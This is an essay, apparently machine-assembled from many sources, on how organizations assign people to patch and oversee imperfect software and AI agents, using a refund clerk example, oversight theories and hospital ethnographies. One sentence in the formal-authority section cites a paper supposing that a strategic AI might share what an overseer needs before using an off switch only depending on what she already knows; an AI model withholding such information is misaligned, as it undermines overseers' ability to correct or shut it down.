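# How organizations redistribute human work around imperfect software, and what it predicts for AI oversight roles

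## Patching work, oversight and authority

Organizations often deploy software before it can do the whole job and assign people to do the rest. Nurses relay alerts from a prediction tool to busy doctors. Contractors label the images that train a classifier, moderators judge the posts that a filter flags, and programmers approve the commands of a coding tool. Sociologists, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have all studied such jobs, usually under different names. The people who hold these jobs care most about whether they have real influence over what the software does and whether the job will still exist once the software improves. Both questions have become pressing as companies deploy AI systems that act on their own, while promising that a person will supervise them.

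For example, a clerk might review refunds for an online shop. When a customer writes in to ask for a refund, software reads the message, looks up the order, compares it with the shop's policy and proposes to pay or to refuse. The clerk sees the proposal on a screen and presses "approve" or "reject".

The clerk is imaginary, but companies sell products of this kind. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, added such agents to its customer service tools. *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원* (최, 2026) describes another AWS feature, which lets an AI system start a refund by submitting the order number and the reason. The system cannot skip or reorder the steps that follow: the eligibility check, a manager's approval and the payout.

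The software in both products is an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or paying out money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the word for systems in which a language model controls the sequence of steps, so a program that only sorted customers' messages by mood would not qualify. The guide lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents.

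An override is a human decision that departs from what the software recommended or was about to do, as when the clerk refuses a refund that the software proposed to pay. She is rubber-stamping if she approves one proposal after another without forming her own judgment.

### Repair work and oversight

Much of the clerk's day goes to repair work, which is the work people do to make a software system function in a real workplace, such as checking, translating, smoothing over conflicts and correcting errors. A customer has ordered under one name and written under another, so she finds the order by hand. A supplier has changed its product codes, and the software now classifies kettles as gift cards, which the shop does not refund. The warehouse ignores automated queries, so she phones.

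The idea of patching work comes from the sociology of technology. In *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala use Christopher Henke and Benjamin Sims's definition of repair as "restoring both social and material order". Elish and Watkins describe the social side in *Repairing Innovation*, a study of a hospital tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. They found nurses managing professional hierarchies so that doctors would pay attention to the scores. *Patchwork*, a study of two waste-handling sites in the United States, uses its title word for the labor that fills the gap between an AI product's promised and actual performance.

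Repair can change a system or just keep it going. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala summarize fieldwork by Kevin Carillon at a public broadcaster. He uses "patching" for fixes that restore service but deliberately leave the root cause in place. The clerk is patching when she corrects the kettles every morning while nobody corrects the product codes. She may have no say in how the refund system works, even if it can't run without her.

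Oversight has a different purpose from patching work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, through monitoring and intervention. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it, whereas repair work tends to fall to whoever is closest to the breakdown. An oversight position is therefore a job, or a defined part of one, that involves monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed.

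Repair keeps the system running, and this can conflict with oversight, which can change or stop what the system does. A clerk who quietly fixes every error hides the fault from anyone who might act on it. The philosopher Langdon Winner even proposed refusing to repair technology, arguing that a breakdown lets people see what it does to them and decide whether they want it. Yet one job often includes both repair and oversight. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its mistakes and reports odd patterns to the people who maintain it.

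### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers often call such a person a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers very different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting these arrangements by the person's causal role. They define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce an output. A human on the loop stands outside a process that runs by default without them, and can prevent, change or reverse its output. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

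A clerk who must press "approve" before any refund goes out is in the loop. If refunds instead go out after ten minutes unless she stops them, she is on the loop, though her screen may look the same. When she goes to lunch, no refunds go out under the first design, but all of them do under the second. A well-known scale of automation from 2000, by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, places the two designs one step apart. Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the kind of causal role the person has, while the scale records only a little more automation. The classification also depends on the decision in question, since the same clerk could be in the loop for refunds above $200 and on the loop for the rest.

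Their most contentious claim is that having to click "approve" on every output does not by itself make a person an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risks. A mandatory click alone meets none of these requirements. It is a step the system needs in order to run, and a timer could replace the clerk if she never reads the proposals.

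A clerk who must approve every claim and reads each one with care surely reduces risk, and nothing in that definition excludes her. She is excluded only by a further premise, that oversight is by nature external to the process overseen. Baum and Laux treat her as both a component of the process and its overseer, but they warn that running a process compromises the distance needed to judge it. Even if one doubts the premise, a required approval is not evidence of oversight.

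The AWS security guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to human review produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends pausing only high-risk actions and giving reviewers enough context to decide. Programmers who approve agents' commands also face the problem of rubber-stamping.

In a small study reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, going through the tests one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

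Corrections from outside the loop can come at three moments. In synchronous oversight, the clerk intervenes before the refund takes effect. The length of the delay doesn't matter, so her review is still synchronous if the shop holds the night's refunds until she has reviewed them in the morning. In asynchronous oversight, she reads last week's refunds and asks for a change in the settings, which helps next week's customers but does not recover the money already paid out. In anticipatory oversight, someone sets limits in advance, such as barring the agent from paying a new account without a receipt, and revises them after seeing how the system behaves.

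Baum and Laux suggest that anticipatory control may still work for AI agents that act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to react. They argue this from the structure of the roles and offer no measurements. If they are right, influence shifts from the clerk toward whoever writes the limits.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Someone can be in the right position and still be ineffective in it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person needs four things to achieve this, each necessary and all together sufficient: knowledge of the system and situation ("epistemic access"), causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

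Knowledge means understanding enough to recognize a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The clerk needs the customer's message and photographs as well as the software's verdict, and she needs to know about the kettles. If she sees a proposal to refuse first, it can draw her attention to whatever supports refusal. One remedy is to let her form her own view before she sees the software's answer, which *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) also recommends.

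Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", which only seem to offer influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default. The clerk has a pseudo-option if an overnight program reverses her rejections, and she may have no option at all if she has only two seconds to press "reject".

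In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a simulated drone crash, overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These self-reports do not show how well anyone supervised.

In this account, self-control depends heavily on how the job is designed. The person must be able to decide on a course of action and carry it out, which takes attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A clerk in the sixth hour of a shift, after hundreds of correct proposals, is in much the same state.

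She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of customers and the shop. A bonus for clearing the queue works against this, and paperwork may too. Sterz and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand when they cannot easily explain their objection.

In this framework, the first three conditions are also the conditions of moral responsibility. So a shop that denies the clerk information, power or rest cannot fairly blame her for a bad refund, whatever her job title. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and the framework deliberately leaves words like "sufficient" open because a refund desk and an operating theater need different amounts of each condition.

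### The case, the rule and the halt

"Causal power" still lumps together powers that organizations often give to different people. We can provisionally divide them into three. Authority over the case is the power to change one outcome, authority over the rule is the power to change the policy or threshold behind many outcomes, and authority over the halt is the power to stop the system.

Suppose the clerk can override the software's decisions on individual claims, and in one week she overrides forty wrong refusals, all for kettles. If she cannot get the product codes corrected, the software will keep wrongly refusing kettle claims. If it starts paying every claim twice, she can reject the duplicates as they appear on her screen, but perhaps only an engineer in another city can switch it off.

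Gaube and colleagues divide oversight somewhat differently, into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the system's overall behavior, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. Their hospital example still assigns each of the three powers to a different person or group. A radiologist corrects one report, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead suspends its use for the conditions it gets wrong. The committee and the clinical lead depend on hearing what the radiologist has seen.

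A person may also hold any of these powers only on paper, which economists describe as the difference between formal and real authority. The power to halt is the hardest to judge because people seldom use it. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so a stop button still gives a clerk causal power even if pressing it would cost the shop a day's sales. It is less clear whether she has that power in any useful sense if she expects to lose her job for pressing the button.

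According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI advises companies to plan for human intervention early in deployment, for example on large refunds. That advice leaves open whether the clerk's job lasts beyond this stage. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) recounts Lilly Irani's research on how people describe this kind of work as a temporary stopgap until engineers solve the problem. The advocacy group Roosevelt Forward objects in *Patchwork Nation* (2025) that the technology's problems persist, and so does the need for people to deal with them.

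Both sides could be right, since the need for the work may persist while the shop hands it to a cheaper contractor. Authority doesn't protect the job either. Roosevelt Forward describes workers who catch mistranslations in permit and benefit applications, and whose corrections then help improve the AI models. A clerk with real power over cases may likewise supply, through her overrides, the examples that make her unnecessary. A manager who controls the review rule can also empty her queue in an afternoon by raising the amount the software may pay without review.

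### What the different kinds of evidence can show

We can therefore read research on nurses, data workers, moderators, officials and programmers with four questions in mind: who can change an individual case, who can change the rule, who can stop the system, and whether the job lasts. Answering all four takes more than one research method.

Ethnographers, who spend long periods watching people work, are best placed to find repair work that appears in no job description. Marja Alastalo and Iiris Lehto did fieldwork with a Finnish healthcare team whose software robot never completely failed or fully worked, and needed constant human help. An observer can also see who telephones whom to get a decision changed. Fieldwork at one or two sites cannot establish how common the pattern is, or what would have happened without the people doing the repair work.

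Interviews and workshops reveal how workers understand their role, including fears and frustrations that nobody can observe directly, but they provide weaker evidence about performance. When the participants in the study by Faas and colleagues called item-by-item checking ineffective, they gave an informed opinion, not a measured error rate.

Records cover far more decisions. AWS advises its customers to log each approval with the time and the reviewer's identity, and such logs can show how fast people decide and how often they override the software. But if the clerk overrides five proposals in a thousand, she may have caught every mistake if the software made five, or at most a tenth of them if it made fifty. The log alone doesn't show how many mistakes the software made, and it records an approval the same way whether or not she considered the proposal.

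Experimenters can get around this by planting errors themselves, so that they know how many a reviewer missed, and by changing one condition at a time to see which ones matter. But these experiments are less realistic. A volunteer who supervises a simulated drone for an hour has no manager, no quota and no job to lose, and has not spent six months watching the software get nearly everything right.

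## What theories of automation and organization predict

Long before companies deployed AI agents, psychologists, economists and anthropologists developed theories that apply to jobs like the refund clerk's. Most of them were writing about other settings, such as chemical plants, airliners, online piecework or the head offices of large firms. But each theory describes a mechanism, which we can use to predict who will influence the outcome and whose job will last, and to work out what evidence would prove the theory wrong.

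### The tasks that designers leave behind

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), considers industrial plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operators keep the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". They usually have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working.

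Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and automation removes the practice that maintains it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in within seconds has no time for that. Something has probably gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the job then takes more skill than usual.

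Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More attention would also not solve the problem of asking an operator to check a computer that was installed because it makes certain decisions better than she does. She cannot follow the calculation as it happens, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgment that the company had found inadequate.

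Suppose the refund clerk used to decide every claim herself. She now sees the software's proposals, nearly all of which are correct, and the claims it cannot settle. The difficult claims become harder because she no longer handles the easy ones that taught her what a normal claim looks like. A colleague hired last month has never decided a claim unaided. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If that concern also holds for refund claims, a trial with experienced staff will make human review look better than it will be in five years.

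Bainbridge's theory applies less directly to an office than to a plant, because a clerk has no manual skill to lose and most refunds can wait an hour. She thought that people free of time pressure could be impressive problem solvers, and that operators who dealt with alarms all day would get plenty of practice. Operators get too little practice when they rarely need to intervene, so the most successful systems may require the most training. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator.

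We should therefore expect reviewers who only monitor to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as the software improves, and those who never did the work themselves to do worst. The theory would be wrong if reviewers who had only monitored for a year caught rare errors as often as colleagues who still decided some cases from scratch.

Bainbridge also expected people to remain involved because some tasks are not worth the cost of automating and because the public will not accept high-risk systems without a human component. A company may therefore keep someone in a job they can no longer do well.

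### The moving last mile

Gray and Suri (2019), an anthropologist and a computer scientist, also gave reason to expect human work to persist because of the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do, which they call the "last mile" of automation. Their book *Ghost Work* is named after their term for paid human work that keeps an apparently automatic service running and that its users do not see. They interviewed and surveyed people who do this work in India and the United States.

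When a company automates a task, the system runs into cases that nobody planned for, and the company pays people to handle them. Their answers help train the software, which gradually takes over those cases, and the workers move on. Meanwhile the company and its customers think of new uses for the software, which again bring cases it can't handle. Gray and Suri call this the "paradox of automation's last mile", in which the effort to eliminate human labor keeps generating new tasks for humans. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Robots are Coming, but We'll Still Have a Global Digital Underclass*, Gray says that with each development "you open up this field of needs that require human insights". Social media companies, for example, faced growing demand to moderate posts only after the web became mainstream.

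This gives workers little security, because the work as a whole can persist while every particular job disappears. Gray and Suri describe tasks as "built to disappear" once a firm has reached its target. When someone corrects the shop's product codes, the clerk is no longer needed to rescue kettle claims. The shop may then extend the software to damaged furniture and need a person to judge photographs of scratched tables, but that person need not be the clerk.

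The total amount of human work falls unless use of the software grows at least as fast as the share of cases needing a person shrinks, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that growth. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims a day and the software passes 10% of them, or 100, to a person. If the software improves until it passes on only 2%, but the shop grows to 5,000 claims a day, people still handle 100. If the share then falls to 0.2% with no further growth, people handle only 10.

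The engineers' view that such work is a stopgap, which Gray and Suri rejected, is more plausible now than it was in 2019. Gray and Suri's examples of tasks that needed human judgment included recognizing sarcasm and amending a tax return, and language models can now do much of both. Their argument also assumes that people will be better than software at whatever tasks come next, which was a safe assumption when each system learned one narrow task. A general model might take on new tasks as they appear, including checking other models, in which case those tasks would no longer create work for people.

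Testing the theory would require counting the paid human hours spent on labeling, repair and review over several generations of models. The count must include contractors, or outsourced work would look like eliminated work. It should also separate the hours the software needs to work from those required by law or public anxiety. If the hours the software needs keep falling toward zero while its uses multiply, the theory is wrong. Finding one new human task would not be enough to defend the theory, since one can always be found.

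### Formal and real authority

A person can keep her job and her right to decide while losing her influence. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain how this happens between a boss and a subordinate. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

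In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone studies them, and some are harmful enough that nobody picks one blindly. The superior learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate becomes informed with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favorite, and she accepts it because their interests overlap enough that she expects it to be better for her than no project. If neither is informed, they choose no project.

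The subordinate therefore decides in effect when he is informed and she is not, which has probability (1 − E)e. Suppose that e is 0.95:

| | E = 0.5 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The superior decides | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The subordinate decides in effect | 0.475 | 0.855 |
| Nobody is informed and nothing happens | 0.025 | 0.045 |

She has the same right to overrule him in both columns.

The superior also chooses how hard to study the projects. Let B be the value to her of her favorite project, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favorite. If she stays ignorant, she gets αeB on average, so becoming informed gains her (1 − αe)B. With e at 0.95, that gain is 0.525B if α is 0.5, but 0.069B if α is 0.98. The better the subordinate serves her interests, the less reason she has to check him, so in this model rubber-stamping can be a sensible use of her time.

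Several other conditions lower E. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and an urgent decision leaves time for only a quick look. When several superiors share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the checking to the others. Aghion and Tirole also discuss the case where the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can stop him afterwards at a cost, much like a human on the loop. She then intervenes only when enough is at stake. If recovering a refund costs the shop $30 in time and goodwill, the clerk will let a mistaken $20 refund stand.

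An uninformed superior can sometimes still exercise control. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the plausible projects would cause her a loss. If she can verify evidence shown to her, she can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. Similarly, a clerk with no time to investigate claims could insist on a receipt.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, so treating software as the subordinate extends their model. Others have extended it in similar ways. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, used the phrase "real machine authority" when asking what happens if a person's judgment worsens as she monitors more situations. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to managers who use AI advice, and argues that a system that selects and frames the options can acquire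 real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off.

The extension is weakest on incentives. A human subordinate works harder at finding good projects when he expects to get his way, so Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always overload its bosses somewhat to encourage their subordinates' initiative. An AI refund agent does not prepare its cases better when the clerk is too busy to interfere, so overloading the clerk has no such benefit. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that anyone hoping to realign an AI agent's incentives must understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, but cannot rely on this kind of conversation to check an AI agent's understanding. A more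 strategic machine would fit the model better. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests that such a machine's willingness to share what a person needs to know before using an off switch could depend on what it believes she already knows.

A second difficulty is that software can be confidently wrong, whereas people in the model either know everything or know that they know nothing. The e of 0.95 is therefore not an accuracy rate. The clerk may also learn about a claim only from the software's summary. If the summary leaves out the customer's photograph, she makes the same mistake as the software while believing that she has checked its work. This violates the model's assumption that E and e are independent, so only information she obtains without relying on the software counts toward E.

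The clerk also has a manager. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that formal authority exists only at the top of an organization, because the boss can always reverse a decision. On that view, the shop can take back the clerk's right to refuse a refund at any time. The argument about initiative then applies to her too, since she has little reason to study claims if a manager routinely reverses her decisions. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer choosing whether a person or an AI system makes a decision. In their model, an employer that wants the person to make an effort to learn is more likely to give that person the decision and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

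The information side of the model still predicts that, among reviewers with identical formal rights, those with more cases, less time or no independent source of information will correct fewer of the software's errors. Offering reviewers a bonus for each error they catch could help distinguish this theory from Bainbridge's. If performance recovers at once, the reviewers had stopped looking because it wasn't worth the effort. If it doesn't, they may have lost the skill.

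Counting overrides is a poor substitute for such tests. Aghion and Tirole suggest the count as one measure of real authority, but warn that subordinates stop proposing what they know their superior will reject. Similarly, if the shop retrains its software on the clerk's rejections, she may override it less often because her earlier rejections changed its behavior.

### Where the blame goes

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that public blame tends to stay with the human operator, even if real authority moves to the software. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Aghion and Tirole, however, report growing support among legal specialists for liability rules that take real authority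 into account, so that a director who supervises only a few activities would be more liable for each.

Drawing on a nuclear accident and an airliner crash, she argues that designers, managers and software come to share control of a system while the rules still name one person as responsible. US aviation regulations, for example, make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. Certification reinforces this, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over control with the specified amount of warning. When the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. Reporters then call it "human error", usually meaning the operator's error and not the designer's.

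Elish expects misplaced blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicized accident, not after every failure. She contrasts her cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software caused massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, and the technicians could not have known from the machine that anything was wrong. She writes about public perception, not legal liability, and her evidence is a few famous accidents, which cannot show how common the pattern is.

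It is also unclear whether people are blamed because they have formal authority or because they are close to the failure. Elish suggests that other motorists may have taken the blame for collisions with Google's self-driving test cars, although they had no authority over those cars. The clerk could be blamed for either reason, since her name is on the approval and she is the last person to handle the refund.

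If the theory is right, people will at first blame a public failure on the person who approved the software's action, even when she lacked the time or information to judge it. Evidence that people instead blame whoever actually had control from the start, including designers or managers, would count against the theory.

### When computerization informs the worker

Shoshana Zuboff offered a more hopeful possibility after several years of fieldwork in offices and factories. According to her website, information technology can automate a task, as earlier machines did, but it also "informates", meaning that it turns the work into a record that people can study. Zuboff (1988) argues in *The Limits of Hierarchy in an Informated Organization* that this information can bring workers more responsibility and authority. If management takes control of it or nobody uses it, workers may become more alienated.

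In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones describes how workers in a paper mill who once judged pulp by touch and smell have to learn to read data on a screen. Some become good at it and may come to understand the process better than their managers do. The managers feel threatened, so they restrict what workers can learn from the system, and they may also use its records to monitor them. Burton-Jones stresses that managers can choose otherwise, and that competition may force them to.

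In the authority model, informating raises E. A clerk who can search last month's claims will see that the software refuses kettle claims forty times a week, a pattern she couldn't have seen from any single claim. She could show the engineers this pattern and gain some influence over the rule. If the shop uses the same records only to time her decisions, she has more reason to approve quickly.

Zuboff thought managers would probably use computers to scrutinize workers in the short term, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IN THE AGE OF THE SMART MACHINE by Shoshana Zuboff* (1988). The information systems scholar Jannis Kallinikos, quoted on Zuboff's website, later judged that time had to some degree supported her gloomier predictions.

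A theory under which reviewers can either gain or lose influence over rules is hard to refute unless it specifies when to expect each outcome. A testable version predicts that reviewers gain influence where they can search the records and act on what they find, and lose it where managers keep the records to themselves. This version would be wrong if access to the records made no difference to reviewers' influence.

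The theories thus lead to five predictions:

- As software becomes more reliable, people who only monitor it catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.
- The total human work that software needs persists from one generation to the next, while particular tasks and jobs disappear.
- Reviewers with the same formal rights correct fewer errors when they have more cases, less time or no independent information.
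- After a public failure, blame falls first on the person who approved the action, even if she had little control over it.
- Reviewers gain influence over rules where they can study the system's records and act on them.

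## Workplace ethnographies of staff who make algorithms work

Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a reviewer with no information of her own loses influence to the software she checks. Zuboff thought the same software could make her better informed and more powerful. Ethnographers have seen both outcomes among nurses, physicians, police officers and court staff who had to turn a score or a recommendation into something their colleagues would act on. Few of them had any formal say over the software, but some still changed its effects.

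### Nurses who relayed sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection and can damage organs within hours. No single test confirms it, and experts disagree about its definition. In November 2018, the emergency department at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model that uses a patient's electronic record to estimate the probability that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours.

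The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the project while the team was building the tool. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) describes the planning stage. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Elish and Watkins published the longer study in 2020. Separate grants paid for Elish's research, but she is also a co-author of the 2019 paper, and most of Sendak's co-authors helped build the tool, so their account is more reliable on how people did the work than on whether the tool succeeded.

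Duke had already tried automatic pop-up alerts, which fired more than 100 times a day for some patients. Staff dismissed 86% of the alerts according to Sendak and colleagues, or 63.4% according to Elish. The new team therefore put a person between the model and the physicians. The model recalculates each patient's risk every hour, and an iPad app shows patients above 60% in red. A nurse on the rapid response team, which helps patients anywhere in the hospital, checks the app and phones the emergency physician in charge of the patient. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list and tracks the remaining steps. If not, the nurse moves the patient to a list of people already screened.

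In Baum and Laux's terms, the nurse was in the loop, because emergency physicians did not see the app and received its warning only if she called them. Yet a clear team rule barred her from diagnosing or treating sepsis herself.

The nurses' calls to emergency physicians were awkward. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) reports that the two groups worked in different parts of the hospital and often did not know each other. The calls also reversed the usual chain of command, in which physicians direct nurses, and the nurse calling had not seen the patient. At the 60% threshold, only about one in five patients flagged as high risk had sepsis, so most calls interrupted a busy physician about a patient who did not have it.

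When a physician asked why the software had flagged a patient, the nurse could not say. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, a nurse who co-led the rapid response team, told WIRED (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*). The model combines medical history with repeated vital signs and laboratory results, and users cannot reliably trace a score back to those inputs. The developers did not try to explain the scores, partly because regulators promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause. Some staff made up explanations. One nurse wrongly believed that the software searched records for keywords, and one doctor advised coworkers to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians.

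The nurses found better answers in the patient's chart. They began reading the full record before calling, which the designers had not planned, so they could present the whole clinical picture and answer questions. They also learned when physicians were least busy and saved up several patients to discuss in one call. According to Data & Society, the research institute that published Elish and Watkins's report, the nurses also asked physicians how they were doing to gauge their mood.

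The nurses bent the rules by saving up calls, because they were supposed to call at once about every high-risk patient. Hao reports that they decided to make only one call a day, while HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* quotes the news site STAT as saying they bundled calls "at times". Emergency patients at Duke who developed sepsis did so about two hours after admission on average, so even a short wait could matter. None of these accounts records how long the nurses held alerts back or whether the delays harmed any patient. STAT also reported that this diplomacy harmed the nurses' well-being.

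The nurses thus influenced when a physician heard a warning, what facts came with it and how seriously the physician took it. They did not decide whether the patient had sepsis or set the 60% threshold, which the team chose after several rounds of reviewing patient charts with clinical experts. A committee of leaders from emergency nursing, emergency medicine, hospital medicine, information technology and the innovation team met monthly to make decisions about workflow. Nurses had indirect input to that committee. Two commented on the app's design, and feedback from the first group of users led to a handful of changes within months.

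Clinical leaders set targets for Sepsis Watch and talked openly about switching it off if it missed them, and an outside board monitored its safety. The team's one-page fact sheet lists concerns from clinical staff as a reason to discontinue use. A nurse could therefore prompt a discussion about stopping the system, but she could not switch it off herself.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the software. Hospital managers reported a dramatic improvement in the care of sepsis patients, but Elish and Watkins wonder whether the nurses' calls helped simply by keeping sepsis on physicians' minds. Duke's clinicians lend this idea some support. They had thought from the start that most treatment failures came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses, and the nurses followed up after each call. The hospital could test this by comparing calls made with the software's scores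 to calls made without them. If the calls matter most, a hospital that sends the alerts straight to physicians to save nurses' time would lose much of the benefit.

Duke also paid for more of this work than many hospitals would. It created a full-time post to connect the project with nurses and other departments, and its developers remained responsible for the tool after launch. Many other American hospitals adopted a ready-made sepsis model from Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records. Later evaluations found it much less accurate than advertised, and Scientific American describes how hospitals made using it a policy and left nurses to deal with its flaws. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that a second version performs better.

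### Physicians who could not reach the vendor

A nurse at Duke could at least take a complaint to the people who had built the software, which physicians in Helsinki could not do despite their higher professional standing.

Their complaint was about Apotti, a health and social care record system that went live in southern Finland in the same month as Sepsis Watch. A company jointly owned by the hospital district, the City of Helsinki and other municipalities adapts it from Epic's software. Apotti is mainly for keeping records, not making predictions, but it prescribes the steps by which physicians enter and find information, so it also matters here who can change a rule.

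*The Darker Qualities of Repair*, by Ruckenstein, reports on four workshops in March 2023 with 25 physicians, nearly all of whom used Apotti every day. Workshops are thinner fieldwork than Elish's observation. The physicians had answered an open invitation, and 18 of the 24 whose questionnaires survived already had a negative view of Apotti. The organizers also invited known supporters, and many of them agreed to come but didn't. Critics were not rare among the region's physicians, however. In a 2021 survey, fewer than 10% agreed that information systems help improve the quality of care, down from 44% before Apotti.

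Much of the physicians' repair work consisted of clicking, because Apotti splits a patient's history into many small entries. A physician looking for a cardiologist's instructions may first have to open notes about a diaper change and a lab test. Physicians also adjusted new colleagues' screens by hand. In one unit they hid most of the twenty tabs because they used only four, and hoped the next update would not undo their work. Some believed they now saw seven patients a day, down from nine, though they had no official figures to prove it.

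These fixes helped one user at a time. To change the system for everyone, physicians had to write to technical support, and some waited more than a year for a reply. One group had sent in several proposals two years earlier, and only one had led to a change. Apotti now fills in the location code on death certificates, a number of about 15 digits that had always been the same. One physician compared the repairs to painting over mold. Another said support staff often answer that they cannot fix a problem because it is in Epic's software, which the regional company has no right to change.

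The physicians still decided how to treat each patient, but they had little influence over the rules they worked under and none over whether the hospital used Apotti. One was thinking of giving up a specialty for private general practice to get away from Apotti.

Duke's hospital also ran on Epic's software. Duke's developers and Epic had agreed that the sepsis model needed more computing power than the record system could provide, so Duke ran the model separately and could still change it. This suggests that professional standing protects a person's decisions about individual cases, while influence over the rule depends more on reaching whoever can change the software. The comparison is rough because one system was a pilot in a single emergency department and the other covered a whole region. Recruitment also exaggerates the contrast, since Elish studied a team that wanted to learn from its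 staff and Ruckenstein heard mainly from people who felt unheard.

### A year of AI-assisted radiation planning

Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they no longer practice. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year looking for such losses in radiation oncology. In this field, specialists called dosimetrists work with physicians and medical physicists to plan how to direct enough radiation at a tumor while sparing healthy tissue. The five-site hospital system in the study had begun using commercial software, which the researchers call RadPlan, to propose a first plan for clinicians to review and adjust. The researchers studied 34 clinicians and 8 administrators through 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked.

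RadPlan succeeded by the hospital's usual measures. Planning took 15% less time, and the plans were slightly better. But the researchers saw that a dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. A physician with 16 years' experience said his inner alarm went off less often when he looked at a plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. A couple of them took longer than they used to when the researchers asked them to make a plan without the software.

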